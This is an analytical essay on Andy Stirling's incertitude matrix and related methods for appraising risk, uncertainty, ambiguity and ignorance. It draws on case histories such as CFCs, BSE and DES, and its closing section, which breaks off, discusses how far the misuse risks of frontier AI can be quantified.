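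From 2012, researchers at the University of East Anglia used the method to study climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. They interviewed specialists individually and held panels with members of the public. The project compared climate engineering with other responses to climate change, such as renewable energy and lower-carbon living, whereas most earlier assessments had framed the question more narrowly. Despite large uncertainties and sharp differences of opinion, measures that cut greenhouse gas emissions consistently outperformed the climate engineering proposals.

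As with organic farming, the wider list of options made the result possible. The result is useful to a government deciding where to put its main effort, but less useful to one that has already decided to cut emissions and wants to know whether to research climate engineering as well, since it can do both.

In Kenya, where most farming policy concentrates on improving maize, a team led by John Thompson asked farmers, scientists, officials and businesses about other crops. The team found that concern about climate change might give people a reason to reconsider maize, but it also found practical obstacles. Farmers doubted that they could sell other produce, and their suppliers were reluctant to deal in root crops such as cassava. These findings came from what people said about the options and would not have appeared in a table of ranks.

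The most recent applications of multi-criteria mapping listed on the University of Sussex's *Publications and resources* page date from 2022. One compares ways of developing groundwater in three African river basins, and another assesses what universities can do to make their research more useful to society.

### What the method cannot do

A mapping study with twelve participants, or even a few dozen, cannot show how common an opinion is. Coburn and colleagues say that mapping studies almost always have too few participants to treat as a statistical sample, so they aim instead to include the full range of reasonable views. The largest of these projects, a European study of obesity policy, had more than 180 interviews, but only about 20 in each of nine countries. Researchers can include only the views they know about, so anyone they didn't think to invite is missing from the map.

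The weighted sum also assumes that a high enough score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Somebody who thinks it wrong to patent a living plant would not accept a patent in return for cheaper food, however cheap. In the pilot, participants could express such objections only outside the scoring, for instance by excluding an option. The current software lets participants define a principle and marks any option that fails it as ruled out.

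Coburn and colleagues compare principles to alphabetical order, in which a word beginning with A comes before one beginning with B whatever letters follow. The comparison shows that someone can consistently refuse to trade a principle off against other considerations, but not how two people with opposed principles could compromise. If one of them has ruled out an option, that person has no bar for it to compare with the other's.

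The pilot involved only specialists and gave them little opportunity to argue with each other. Citizens' panels, like those in Camden, correct both faults but need much more time. The manual describes an interview with a specialist who is comfortable with numbers, and tells researchers to adapt the interview for other people.

Even when researchers have corrected these faults, the map does not determine which option to choose. The environmental justice project EJOLT tells campaigners in its guide to such methods that comparing positions "may (or may not)" end in a clear result. The software can combine all the participants' views into a single ranking, but Coburn and colleagues advise great caution about using it, since somebody has to decide how much weight to give each person. If a study includes six people from industry and three campaigners, weighting everyone equally gives industry twice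 the campaigners' influence.

### What officials and a minister made of the pilot

Several civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. But when he finally presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she welcomed them. Stirling says she immediately saw the value of having different perspectives on a range of policies, and he concludes that the obstacle was some of the people around her.

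The civil servants had a point, because an official who has to approve or reject one variety of oilseed rape under an existing law can't do much with a ranking of organic farming. But at least one finding was directly useful to the government, since it showed that the government's preference for voluntary controls had little support outside its own circle. A minister has good reason to want that information before making an announcement, though her officials have less reason to show it to her, as they may already have drafted the policy.

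The story is also Stirling's own account of how people received his work, and it concerns one minister. He does not report that she changed any decision as a result. In their peer-reviewed paper, Stirling and Mayer claim only "modest insights for policymaking", which is a fairer description of what the pilot achieved.

### The 2003 review of GM science

Stirling cites the UK's 2003 science review of GM crops as an example of similar openness in an official expert committee. He calls advice plural if it gives an even-handed account of several reasonable interpretations, and conditional if it states the questions, assumptions, values or intentions behind each one. For a GM crop, a plural report might say that some ecologists expect little harm to farmland birds and others expect a lot. It would also be conditional if it explained that the first group assumes farmers will leave weeds at the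 edges of their fields and the second assumes they will not. A minister could then consider whether to require farmers to leave those weeds.

The review was plural in this sense because its reports included divergent views, but it is less clear from Stirling's description that it was also conditional. A minister can learn from a list of disagreements that experts differ, but the list does not help her choose unless she can also see what each opinion depends on.

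Stirling claims that plural advice makes political interference easier to see, but not that it prevents interference. His evidence, the minuted attempts to damage his career, is rather weak, because any committee that keeps honest minutes could record such attempts, whatever form its advice takes. His point about co-operation on the panel is stronger, because members who could publish both interpretations had less to lose by admitting that the opposing one was reasonable.

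## Ignorance, where some outcomes have not been thought of

A participant in a mapping interview can score an option only on outcomes that somebody has thought of. Under ignorance, these may not include all the important ones.

A tomato grower who worries that a meteorite will hit the greenhouse can add a row to the table and give it a tiny probability. An outcome that nobody has thought of has no row, even if it is very likely. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were bound to damage the ozone layer if factories kept making them in large amounts, but for decades no risk assessment included that damage.

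The European Environment Agency distinguishes societal ignorance, in which nobody knows about a danger, from institutional ignorance, in which somebody knows but the people making the decision do not. If a hospital prescribes a drug without knowing that doctors in another city have linked it to deafness, the ignorance is institutional, and a phone call could solve the problem. If no doctor anywhere has noticed the link, the ignorance is societal, and only research or luck will reveal the link. If a regulator has heard the warning and does nothing, "neglect" is a better word than "ignorance".

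### Three surprises and their dates

Stirling's usual examples of ignorance are CFCs, BSE and endocrine-disrupting chemicals, which interfere with the body's hormones. In his 2016 chapter, he says that both the outcomes and the mechanisms behind them were unexpected, so analysts had nothing to enter in the formula. But in his 2012 article on bioscience, he says that people outside formal risk assessment noticed early warnings of all three. Both statements can be true if they refer to different years.

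CFCs seemed safe because they hardly react with anything under ordinary conditions, and they replaced more obviously hazardous substances. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland described a chemical mechanism by which CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Even Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales*, a critical review of the European Environment Agency's case studies, accepts that the damage came as a complete surprise.

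After 1974 ozone loss was a known possible outcome and only its probability was in doubt, so the case had moved from ignorance to uncertainty. A satellite programme set up to monitor ozone then detected large losses, but analysts set the readings aside as suspect. Scientists confirmed the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, during an experiment with a different purpose. According to Farman's *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and ministers in Brussels accepted the need to phase them out completely in March 1989. Farman, who helped discover the hole, credits good fortune more than good judgement.

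*The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) describes the treaty as an immediate response to the 1974 warning, whereas the European Environment Agency describes the years before 1985 as regulatory neglect. Thirteen years is fairly quick for a worldwide treaty, but some users of CFCs moved much faster. Johnson & Johnson stopped using them in its aerosols in 1977, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*

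BSE fits the ignorance cell less well. Vets identified it as a new disease of cattle in 1986, although the historian Waddington says it had probably been present since the 1970s. Ignorance describes those years of undetected cattle disease, but American authorities had already considered the danger to people. They had thought since the 1970s that scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, might be linked to Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in humans, and they had banned infected animals from the food chain.

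British officials considered the possibility that BSE could harm people and judged it remote. They had some reason to, since people had eaten sheep with scrapie for generations without obvious harm. But they were slow to test their assumptions. Research on whether cows passed BSE to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. Experiments on whether scrapie could infect cattle began in 1996. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food chain, yet ministers kept citing the lack of evidence of harm.

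Domeneghetti recounts in *Did mad cow disease cause Brexit?* that the health secretary admitted in March 1996 that BSE had reached humans, with ten confirmed cases. Some of the officials responsible later called their approach ultra-precautionary, but van Zwanenberg and Millstone reject that claim in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*. The human form of BSE therefore belongs mostly under uncertainty, and Britain's slow response to it was neglect.

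Endocrine-disrupting chemicals have no single first warning, because the term covers many substances. One of the clearest cases is diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the patients' daughters, an effect nobody had expected. But trials had already shown in 1953 that the drug did not work for some groups of women and harmed them. The European Environment Agency thinks the case was closer to institutional ignorance than to deliberate neglect, because people failed to appreciate those results at the time.

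| Hazard | What nobody knew | What some people knew |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Until 1974, that they could destroy ozone | From 1974, how they could do it |
| BSE | Until 1986, that cattle had a new disease | From the 1970s, that a similar sheep disease might affect people |
| DES | Until 1971, that it could cause cancer in patients' daughters | From 1953, that it did not work for some women |

Each case began with ignorance, as Stirling says, but much of the harm came after somebody had relevant knowledge. The same is true of many of the other histories the European Environment Agency collected. The preface to its first volume, quoted in the agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. Better ways of handling ignorance would not have done much to increase political will.

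### A row for "something else"

Shackle saw no sensible way to choose a probability for unlisted outcomes, but an analyst could still try to assign them one. Suppose the council adds a row to its flood table for "something else" and gives it a probability of 0.01, taken from the row for no flood. The council must also put a figure on the damage, with no evidence to base it on. A figure of £1 million would add £10,000 to the expected yearly loss of £50,000, while £100 million would add £1 million, 20 times the original expected loss.

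The row may also make no difference to the decision. If the council adds the same amount to the expected loss whether it builds the embankment or the stronger bridge, the embankment still saves £17,500 a year and the bridge still saves £15,000. The council would need a reason to expect worse surprises from one of them before the row could change its choice.

The idea works better for products with a long record. If 30 of the last 1,000 new medicines had turned out to have a serious side effect that nobody had listed, a regulator could expect the same of about 3 per cent of the next batch. (These figures are invented.) That would help the regulator decide how much to spend on checking patients after a medicine goes on sale. But doctors still would not know whether to check the patients' livers or their hearing, and an entirely new kind of treatment would have no such record.

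### Monitoring, reversibility and flexibility

Some precautions are useful even when nobody can name the danger. Monitoring, for example, is meant to catch harm early, and it works best when researchers have measured normal conditions before a product comes into use. If a lake has always had about 200 pairs of grebes, a count of 90 pairs is a warning even if nobody expected a particular chemical to harm them.

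Monitoring still depends on what people choose to measure and whether they believe the results. The ozone satellite collected the right data, but its analysts discounted them. More research can also reveal further ignorance. The European Environment Agency cites a Canadian model of several fish species. Its predictions became less reliable as scientists added biological data.

Reversibility is how much of the harm people can undo once they find it. Suppose farmers stop using two pesticides when someone discovers a problem. One has a half-life in soil of one month, and the other has a half-life of ten years. A year later, about 0.02 per cent of the first is left in the soil, compared with about 93 per cent of the second. A regulator could know both half-lives before approving either pesticide, without any idea what the problem would be.

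CFCs and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, were new, long-lasting and able to spread around the world. The European Environment Agency argues that these properties should have been a warning from the start, and also recommends checking whether a chemical builds up in living things. None of these signs proves that a substance is harmful. Glass, for example, lasts for centuries and does little damage. A regulator should therefore ask more questions about a persistent substance, but persistence alone doesn't justify a ban.

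Flexibility is the ability to change course at a reasonable cost. If a heating fuel turns out to be harmful, a town that pipes hot water to its homes from one central boiler can replace that boiler, whereas a town with a boiler in every house would have to replace thousands. Collingridge similarly argued for technologies that people can correct cheaply. Stirling adds that societies often get locked into a choice even when markets are competitive, citing narrow-gauge railways and the QWERTY keyboard.

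### Diversity and what it costs

If one option may fail for a reason nobody has thought of, having several is safer. But a country that burns both coal and gas may be less well protected than one that combines gas with wind power, because coal and gas have more in common. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) therefore breaks diversity down into variety (the number of options), balance (how evenly people rely on them) and disparity (how different they are from each other).

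His measure combines all three:

D = sum over all pairs of (dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two options in the mix, and dᵢⱼ is the disparity between them. Each pair counts once. Suppose the disparity is 0.2 between gas and coal, and 0.8 between wind and either of them.

| Electricity mix | Calculation | D |
|---|---|---|
| Half gas, half coal | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Half gas, half wind | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.2 |
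| 90% gas, 10% wind | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.072 |
| A third each of gas, coal and wind | (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) × ⅓ × ⅓ | 0.2 |

Replacing coal with wind makes the first mix four times as diverse. Adding coal to an even mix of gas and wind leaves D at 0.2, because the extra variety only offsets the greater share of similar fuels.

To work out the disparities, an analyst rates each option on attributes such as its fuel and where that fuel comes from, treats the ratings as coordinates, and measures the distance between the points. People can reasonably choose different attributes and weights, so Stirling presents D as a way to compare their views, not as an objective index. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, thinks the measure leaves open how to combine variety with balance, and prefers to measure variety, balance and disparity separately.

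A more basic problem with using D against ignorance is that the analyst can rate only differences that people already know about. Gas plants and wind farms may look very different but use the same control software, and one fault in it could stop both. Diversity protects against an unknown failure only if the failure leaves part of the mix unaffected.

Diversity also has a price, since it usually means using options that seem worse. It can add transaction costs and make it harder to hold anyone accountable, and it sacrifices some of the savings from standard parts and large scale. Stirling suggests adding δ × D to the average performance of the mix, where δ is a number that represents how much somebody values diversity. (His full formula also allows for options that help or hinder each other.) Suppose gas scores 10 for performance, wind scores 6, and δ is 10:

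| Share of wind | Average performance | D | Performance + 10 × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 25% | 9 | 0.15 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.2 | 10 |

The best mix here is a quarter wind. If δ is 5 or less, using only gas is best. A person who trusts the performance scores should choose a low δ, and one who expects surprises a high one, but no evidence can settle the exact figure. Stirling also warns that people appeal to diversity to promote an option they favour for other reasons. A wind company might do so in this country, or a gas company in a country that gets most of its electricity from wind.

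### Precaution as a way of appraising

Under the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not delay cost-effective measures just because the science is not fully certain. Stirling treats the principle mainly as a reason to examine a proposal more widely before deciding, though many people read it as a rule about when to ban things. The decision may be to require a label, a licence or a monitoring programme instead of a ban.

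In *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency gives examples of what a wider appraisal would include. Regulators assessed MTBE, a fuel additive that helped take lead out of petrol, with experts on engines and air pollution. They paid little attention to groundwater, although information was already available that MTBE persists there and makes water taste and smell unpleasant. A water engineer on the panel might well have raised these problems.

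Wider appraisal also means checking the claimed benefits. If doctors had taken the 1953 trials of DES seriously, they would have prescribed it less and prevented some of the later cancers. This is one of the strongest arguments for Stirling's approach, because the appraisal would have reduced a harm that nobody yet suspected.

The case studies are weaker evidence for precaution in general. Stirling and Wynne were on the editorial team of the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues), so the collection is not an independent test of their ideas. It also consists mostly of hazards that turned out to be real, which makes early caution look better than it would in a random sample of new products. The European Environment Agency's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* acknowledges critics' objection that regulators who follow the precautionary principle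 will often restrict harmless things. The second volume examines 88 claimed false alarms, and the agency believes that these support precaution too. The agency counts only five of its 34 case studies as examples of precautionary action.

### Whether ignorance can favour one option

A doubt that applies equally to every option, such as the GM committee's "unknown unknowns", gives no reason to reject any of them. It applies to doing nothing too, since a food shortage may also have unknown effects. A regulator who cites unknown dangers against a new pesticide but not against the old one is inconsistent.

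Stirling agrees, and says precaution should apply equally to all the options. This answers the charge of bias, but any reason to prefer one option has to come from known differences between them, such as how long each pesticide lasts, how widely farmers will use it and how much experience people have with it. The regulator cannot predict the surprise, but can reasonably expect it to be harder to put right if the chemical stays in the soil for decades.

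Surprises can also be good. A new pesticide might protect bees from a disease that nobody has yet identified, and a refusal would lose that benefit without anyone noticing. Waiting is still safer if the regulator can approve the pesticide later but cannot remove it from the soil. The argument for waiting is much weaker for a vaccine during an epidemic, because deaths during the delay are also irreversible.

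### Peterson's case against a decision rule

Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, argues that the principle is empty unless its supporters agree on a version precise enough to guide decisions. He claims that any such version would be unreasonable, because it would conflict with basic principles of rational choice.

He starts from a condition that he thinks every supporter would accept. If one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, people should prefer the other act. He then shows that this is inconsistent with three other conditions taken together:

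- Dominance: people should prefer an act that turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in some circumstances.
- Total order: people can rank all acts consistently.
- The Archimedean condition: if an act makes a worse non-fatal outcome more likely, some reduction in the chance of death would exactly make up for it.

The last of these causes most of the trouble. Suppose two drugs have these side effects:

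| | Death | Fever | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Drug B | 0.9% | 20% | 79.1% |

Drug B causes more fevers and fewer deaths than drug A. The Archimedean condition implies that some reduction in deaths makes the two drugs equally good, and we can suppose that this reduction is 0.1 percentage points. But drug B is less likely to kill, so Peterson's precautionary condition requires people to prefer it, which contradicts the two drugs being equally good.

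The argument is sound against a rule that puts a lower chance of death ahead of everything else, but supporters of precaution need not accept such a rule. The Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures, which suggests that governments may weigh a small reduction in danger against its cost. Peterson's condition also requires people to know which act is more likely to be fatal, and they may not know this under ignorance.

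Peterson accepts precaution as a guide to what people should believe. He thinks a risk assessor should worry more about calling a dangerous substance safe than about calling a safe one dangerous, because the first mistake can be disastrous and the second seldom is. He does not accept the rule that people must assume a product is dangerous until someone proves it safe. Many people already believe that GM food is safe, and he thinks that rule alone gives them no reason to change their minds. Stirling asks only that regulators discuss openly who should have to prove what, so their positions are closer than the title of Peterson's article suggests.

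Peterson's main example also supports Stirling. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after taking a new drug, TGN1412, in a clinical trial. British regulators blamed an unprecedented biological action of the drug, not a mistake by the companies. But the staff had given it to all six at almost the same time. If they had waited to see how the first volunteer reacted, they could have protected the other five without knowing what might go wrong.

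Stirling replies that precaution was never meant as a decision rule, but that means two regulators could follow every step of his appraisal and still reach opposite decisions. He points out that principles such as proportionality also need more detailed methods before anyone can apply them. In a trial like the one in London, precaution is a good reason to leave time between volunteers, but the doctors would still have to decide how long.

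## Objections to the matrix as a whole

Someone can accept Stirling's account of each of the four states and still doubt that a two-axis table is the right way to arrange them.

### Whether the axes are independent

The matrix's ambiguity cell is for cases with a sound basis for probabilities but poorly defined outcomes. It is hard to see how a case could have both, because a probability is always the probability of some outcome. If a ministry cannot say what it means by "harm to bees", for example, nobody can tell it how likely that harm is.

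The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food safety, builds this point into its methods. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) hold that experts can in principle give a subjective probability for any well-defined question. They say experts should not give one for a badly defined question, and doubt that scientists should assess such a question at all. A question is well defined if a study could in principle answer it, even if that study would be too large to carry out. For example, a question about the average weight of everyone in the EU at a given moment is well defined, although nobody could weigh them all at once.

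The best reply on Stirling's behalf is that each side may have firm figures for its own description of the outcome. Suppose a beekeeper takes "harm to bees" to mean that a hive dies over the winter, and an ecologist takes it to mean that a field loses at least one species of wild bee. Suppose also that large trials show a pesticide raises the chance of losing a hive from 10 to 11 per cent, and the chance of losing a wild species from 5 to 30 per cent (these figures are invented). Both descriptions pass EFSA's test and both sets of figures are sound. The ministry still has no single probability of harm to bees, because the pesticide raises the chance of harm by one percentage point under the beekeeper's description and by 25 under the ecologist's.

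Good probabilities can therefore coexist with ambiguity, as long as "poorly defined" means that people define the outcome differently. But the reply also shows that the axes are not fully independent. If a third person defines harm as a fall in the number of bees over the next fifty years, nobody has a sound probability for that outcome, and the case moves down a row because the description changed. An analyst has to define the outcome before asking how good the probabilities are, and then ask again for every other definition.

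EFSA's procedure removes ambiguity at the start by having its assessors agree on the question with the decision-makers. The beekeeper and the ecologist have no say in that agreement. If the ministry chooses to ask about hives, it will receive a sound probability, and the ecologist's concern will not affect that probability.

The ignorance cell raises a related problem. Benford and colleagues attribute to Stirling the claim that nobody can give probabilities without a complete list of possibilities, and reply that an expert can judge one well-defined outcome without knowing all the alternatives. They are right about single outcomes. A fire officer in 1960 could have soundly estimated the probability that a refrigerator would catch fire without having heard of damage to the ozone layer. But risk assessment adds up all the outcomes, and the total would still have omitted that damage. Benford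 and colleagues accept that all scientific advice depends on assumptions about unknown unknowns, and warn that people tend to underestimate alternatives that nobody has spelled out.

### What a heuristic can rule out

Most real cases belong in several cells at once. The council's flood table involved good records of minor floods, poor records of severe ones, a disputed meadow and a forgotten waste tip. A case can also move between cells over time. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*, which applies Stirling's table to four cases, describes how people may treat a disease as a manageable risk at one moment and face ignorance about it at another.

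The disputes that Stirling puts under ambiguity also arise in the risk cell. In his 2012 article on bioscience, he says that analysts working under risk still have to decide which options to include, how to weigh benefits against harms, how to share them across society and how much protection is enough. If people could always dispute those choices, the risk cell would be empty, but in practice they often agree. For example, few people object when a transport ministry counts every road death equally.

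Stirling accepts that the categories overlap, which is why he calls the table a heuristic (a rough aid to thinking) rather than a taxonomy. A heuristic has a lower standard to meet, but critics can still object that if any case can fall into any cell, the table excludes nothing.

The matrix does rule out some mistaken inferences, which are common enough to make it useful. An analyst who has a sound probability for every outcome on the list cannot conclude that the assessment is complete. A ministry cannot assume that another trial will end an argument between a beekeeper and an ecologist who already accept each other's figures.

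The matrix is a heuristic and doesn't rank the council's problems by importance. It gives no reason to pay a hydrologist before consulting the people who use the meadow. To set priorities, the council has to go back to its calculation, which showed that its decision depends on the probability of a severe flood, and then check whether counting the meadow would change the decision too.

A fair test of whether Stirling's matrix improves decisions would give the same problem to committees that use it and committees that do not, then compare their decisions. Kutej and Rass report that researchers rarely compare methods in this way.

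### Who decides where a case belongs

In his 2012 article, Stirling denies that the table sorts knowledge into objectively better and worse conditions, and describes risk as the state in which people feel they have complete, high-quality knowledge. But in the same article he criticises analysts who insist on their favourite techniques "even when they are inapplicable", and in his 2016 chapter he calls risk assessment "quite simply inapplicable" under some kinds of incertitude. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if an analyst feels sure of her figures, the case is one of risk for her, and Stirling seems to have no grounds for telling her she has chosen the wrong method.

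He could answer that a judgement can be subjective and still be poorly supported. Benford and colleagues take this view of probabilities. They call uncertainty "personal and temporal" because it belongs to particular assessors at a particular time, but they still expect those assessors to document their evidence and reasoning. An engineer who estimates that a reactor will have one large release in a million years may feel confident, but cannot point to a record of correct predictions. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* also implies a distinction between how confident people feel and how well supported their judgements are, since it allows that people may be in a state of ignorance without acknowledging it. That would be impossible if ignorance consisted only of how people regarded their own knowledge.

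This objection, like the Bayesian one, is easier to answer if the cell a problem belongs in depends on what people can justify to each other. But Stirling's conclusion then has to be weaker. The engineer may learn something by multiplying her figures together, but she cannot expect the result to settle the matter for people who have good reasons to doubt the figures. Risk assessment outside the risk cell is therefore insufficient rather than "inapplicable", and this weaker claim still covers most of his examples.

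People may also choose whichever cell suits them. Stirling warns in the 2016 chapter that established interests are the most likely to get a regulator to adopt their view of the evidence, though he adds that all sides try. He is mainly concerned about pressure to treat everything as risk, but some parties gain from the opposite. A company with a harmful product may well prefer doubt, since doubt is a reason to wait, and Stirling's own list of self-serving interpretations of uncertainty includes asbestos, tobacco and lead in petrol.

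A committee could ask each party to support its choice:

| Party | Cell it may prefer | What it should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a new pesticide | Risk | Correct predictions about similar chemicals |
| Maker of an old pesticide facing a ban | Uncertainty | Reasonable estimates on both sides of the point where the decision changes |
| Official who wants to postpone a decision | Ambiguity | Groups who would still disagree if they accepted the same facts |
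| Campaigner against the new pesticide | Ignorance | A known feature, such as persistence in soil, that would make a surprise harder to put right |

Campaigners who argue that a product belongs under ignorance have the hardest task, because nobody can produce evidence of a danger that nobody has thought of. Honest people will also disagree about how to fill in the matrix. But opportunistic choices are easier to spot when people give reasons for them, especially if a company calls its own product well understood and demands years of further research on a rival's. The matrix does not require a committee to apply the same standard to both products, so the committee has to add that rule itself.

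### A matrix for people who build models

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, propose a different matrix for analysts who use models to advise governments. They define uncertainty as any departure from complete determinism, so their word covers about as much as Stirling's "incertitude". They describe each uncertainty in three ways:

- Location is where it enters the model. It may be in the context (what the model includes and how people frame the problem), the structure of the model, the inputs or the parameters, which are the model's constants.
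- Level is how far knowledge falls short. Statistical uncertainty can be expressed in probabilities. Under scenario uncertainty, analysts can list possibilities but not say how likely they are. Under recognised ignorance, they have little basis even for scenarios.
- Nature is the reason for the uncertainty. It may be a lack of knowledge, which research can reduce, or variability, such as changes in the weather, which research cannot remove.

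In Walker and colleagues' uncertainty matrix, statistical and scenario uncertainty are close to Stirling's risk and uncertainty. The matrix has a column for recognised ignorance but none for total ignorance, in which people do not know that they do not know. None of its levels corresponds to ambiguity. Walker and colleagues discuss rival ways of framing a problem under "context", but they deliberately leave out the question of how policy-makers should value the outcomes.

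Suppose a ministry is assessing a new weedkiller that may wash into a river. The two schemes classify its questions as follows:

| Question | Stirling's state | Location | Level | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard will it rain after spraying? | Risk | Input | Statistical | Variability |
| What is the half-life in local soil? | Uncertainty | Parameter | Scenario | Lack of knowledge |
| How much will farmers spray in ten years' time? | Uncertainty | Input | Scenario | Mostly variability |
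| Is the loss of wild flowers at field edges a harm? | Ambiguity | Context | No good fit | No good fit |
| Could it break down into something harmful that nobody has tested for? | Ignorance | Model structure | Recognised ignorance | Lack of knowledge |

The half-life and the farmers' behaviour fall into the same cell of Stirling's table, but Walker's matrix separates them. The distinction is useful for planning research, because longer soil trials could establish the half-life, but no trial could establish how much farmers will spray in ten years.

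Invented figures can again illustrate the difference between rain and half-life. Farmers spray 100 grams on each hectare, and a storm comes 120 days later. If the half-life is 30 days, 6.25 grams remain in the soil, and if it is 60 days, 25 grams remain. A light storm washes 1 per cent of the remainder into the river and a heavy one washes away 4 per cent. The river may receive from about 0.06 grams to 1 gram per hectare, a 16-fold range. If trials then show that the half-life is 30 days, the range narrows to between 0.06 and 0.25 grams. The remaining fourfold range comes from the weather. More soil trials would not narrow it, but the ministry could reduce the harm by requiring strips of grass beside the river.

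Walker's distinction between lack of knowledge and variability therefore adds something missing from Stirling's table, though it is less clear-cut than the example suggests. Walker and colleagues say that separating the two is often a matter of convenience and judgement, and that research sometimes increases uncertainty by showing that a process is more complicated than anyone had thought.

Stirling's table is more helpful for the wild flowers. It classifies them as a matter of disagreement and lists methods for exploring it, such as multi-criteria mapping. Walker's matrix includes the question of what the model should cover, but its columns don't show that people would still disagree after everything had been measured. A ministry that used only Walker's matrix could estimate the level of the chemical in the river very well and still not understand why conservationists opposed the product.

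Neither scheme is proven. Walker and colleagues also call their matrix a heuristic, and they had not tested it on cases when they published it. Their matrix takes much more work to complete because every part of a model needs its own entries, whereas a committee could fill in Stirling's four cells in an afternoon. The ministry could start with Stirling's table to find out which questions people agree on, then use Walker's to plan research into those questions.

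### Calling all of it risk

Some risk scientists reject Stirling's narrow use of "risk". Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, adopt a definition that Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn published in 2009. It defines risk as uncertainty about the consequences of an activity, together with how severe those consequences are for something people value. All four of Stirling's states then count as risk, and an analyst can begin without first deciding whether there is a sound basis for probabilities.

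Instead, the analyst gives a probability or a range and grades the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. A range of 25 to 50 per cent, for instance, means she thinks the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than getting heads in one. The grade serves much the same purpose as Keynes's weight of evidence. The council's hydrologist could put the yearly probability of a severe flood between 0.005 and 0.02 and grade the knowledge behind that range as weak. A weak grade is not a criticism of the hydrologist, because even a careful assessment should receive one if it is based on few records.

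This handles matters of degree better than a table with two rows does. It would also improve much of current practice. In the studies of hiring software that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, researchers gave results without any estimate of variability about three quarters of the time.

However, a minister cannot tell from a weak grade alone what is wrong. The analyst may have had too few tests or missed an outcome, or people may disagree about what to count, and these problems need different remedies. Aven and Renn's definition refers to something that people value but gives no guidance for cases where they value different things. Stirling also complains that among regulators everything beyond probabilities is "denied even a name". Calling all of it "risk" could make that worse, because officials used to the formula may expect a number whenever they hear the word.

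Kutej and Rass sort the available methods into five families: probabilistic methods, methods for vague or partial beliefs such as fuzzy logic, structured ways of questioning experts, diagrams, and hybrids of these. They conclude that no single approach is enough, and advise analysts to consider the available data and the kind of answer the decision requires, as well as the type of uncertainty. This improves on Stirling's table, which links methods only to states of knowledge. For example, a regulator who is legally required to give a figure cannot submit a set of interviews, even if interviews suit the problem well.

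Their treatment of ambiguity and ignorance, the right-hand side of Stirling's table, is weaker. They class ambiguity as a lack of knowledge, which they say better data and research can reduce. That is true of a vague definition but not of the argument about wild flowers, although they do recommend stating people's values openly when a decision involves several goals. They treat ignorance as a separate category, but the first step of their procedure for choosing a method, which they say still needs testing, covers only randomness, lack of knowledge and mixtures of the two. A ministry that followed the procedure would need another way to prepare for a harmful breakdown product that nobody had thought to test for.

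## How far the probabilities of frontier AI hazards can be measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and developers worry, among other things, that these models will help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Both outcomes are fairly clear, because a company can tell when criminals have locked its files and demanded a ransom, and hardly anyone would dispute that a deliberate epidemic is a harm.

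These two hazards are therefore better candidates for Stirling's risk cell than most other AI hazards. But risk in the strict sense also requires a sound record of past cases or predictions, and causes that stay the same.

### Five factors and the data behind them

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected yearly harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying four factors. These are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Success depends on the victim's defences as well as the attacker's skill, and tests of AI models mostly measure skill, so it helps to separate the two:

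expected harm = actors × attempts × capability × defence × consequence

Here, capability is the probability that the attacker could carry out every step against an undefended target, and defence is the probability that the target's defences then fail to stop the attack.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 criminals each make five attempts a year, with a capability of 0.6, a defence factor of 0.1 and damage of £200,000 per success. They would succeed 300 times a year and do £60 million of damage. If the defence factor could be anything from 0.01 to 0.5, the damage could be anything from £6 million to £300 million, and a more exact figure for capability would not narrow that range much.

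| Factor | Evidence about cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Actors | Very little, since criminal groups do not publish their size |
| Attempts | Mostly attacks that victims noticed and chose to report |
| Capability | Repeated tests of AI models on simulated networks |
| Defence | Few success rates for particular kinds of attacker and victim |
| Consequence | Estimates of total losses, which vary widely |

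According to Murray and colleagues, attackers mostly reveal their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Sources give very different values for the same statistic, and figures more than a year old may no longer apply.

Even the total losses are hard to establish. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaints centre recorded only $16.6 billion for 2024. The FBI counts only losses reported to it, so the two figures are compatible, but an analyst who used the lower one would start with about a thirtieth of the estimated harm.

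### A simulated attack on a company network

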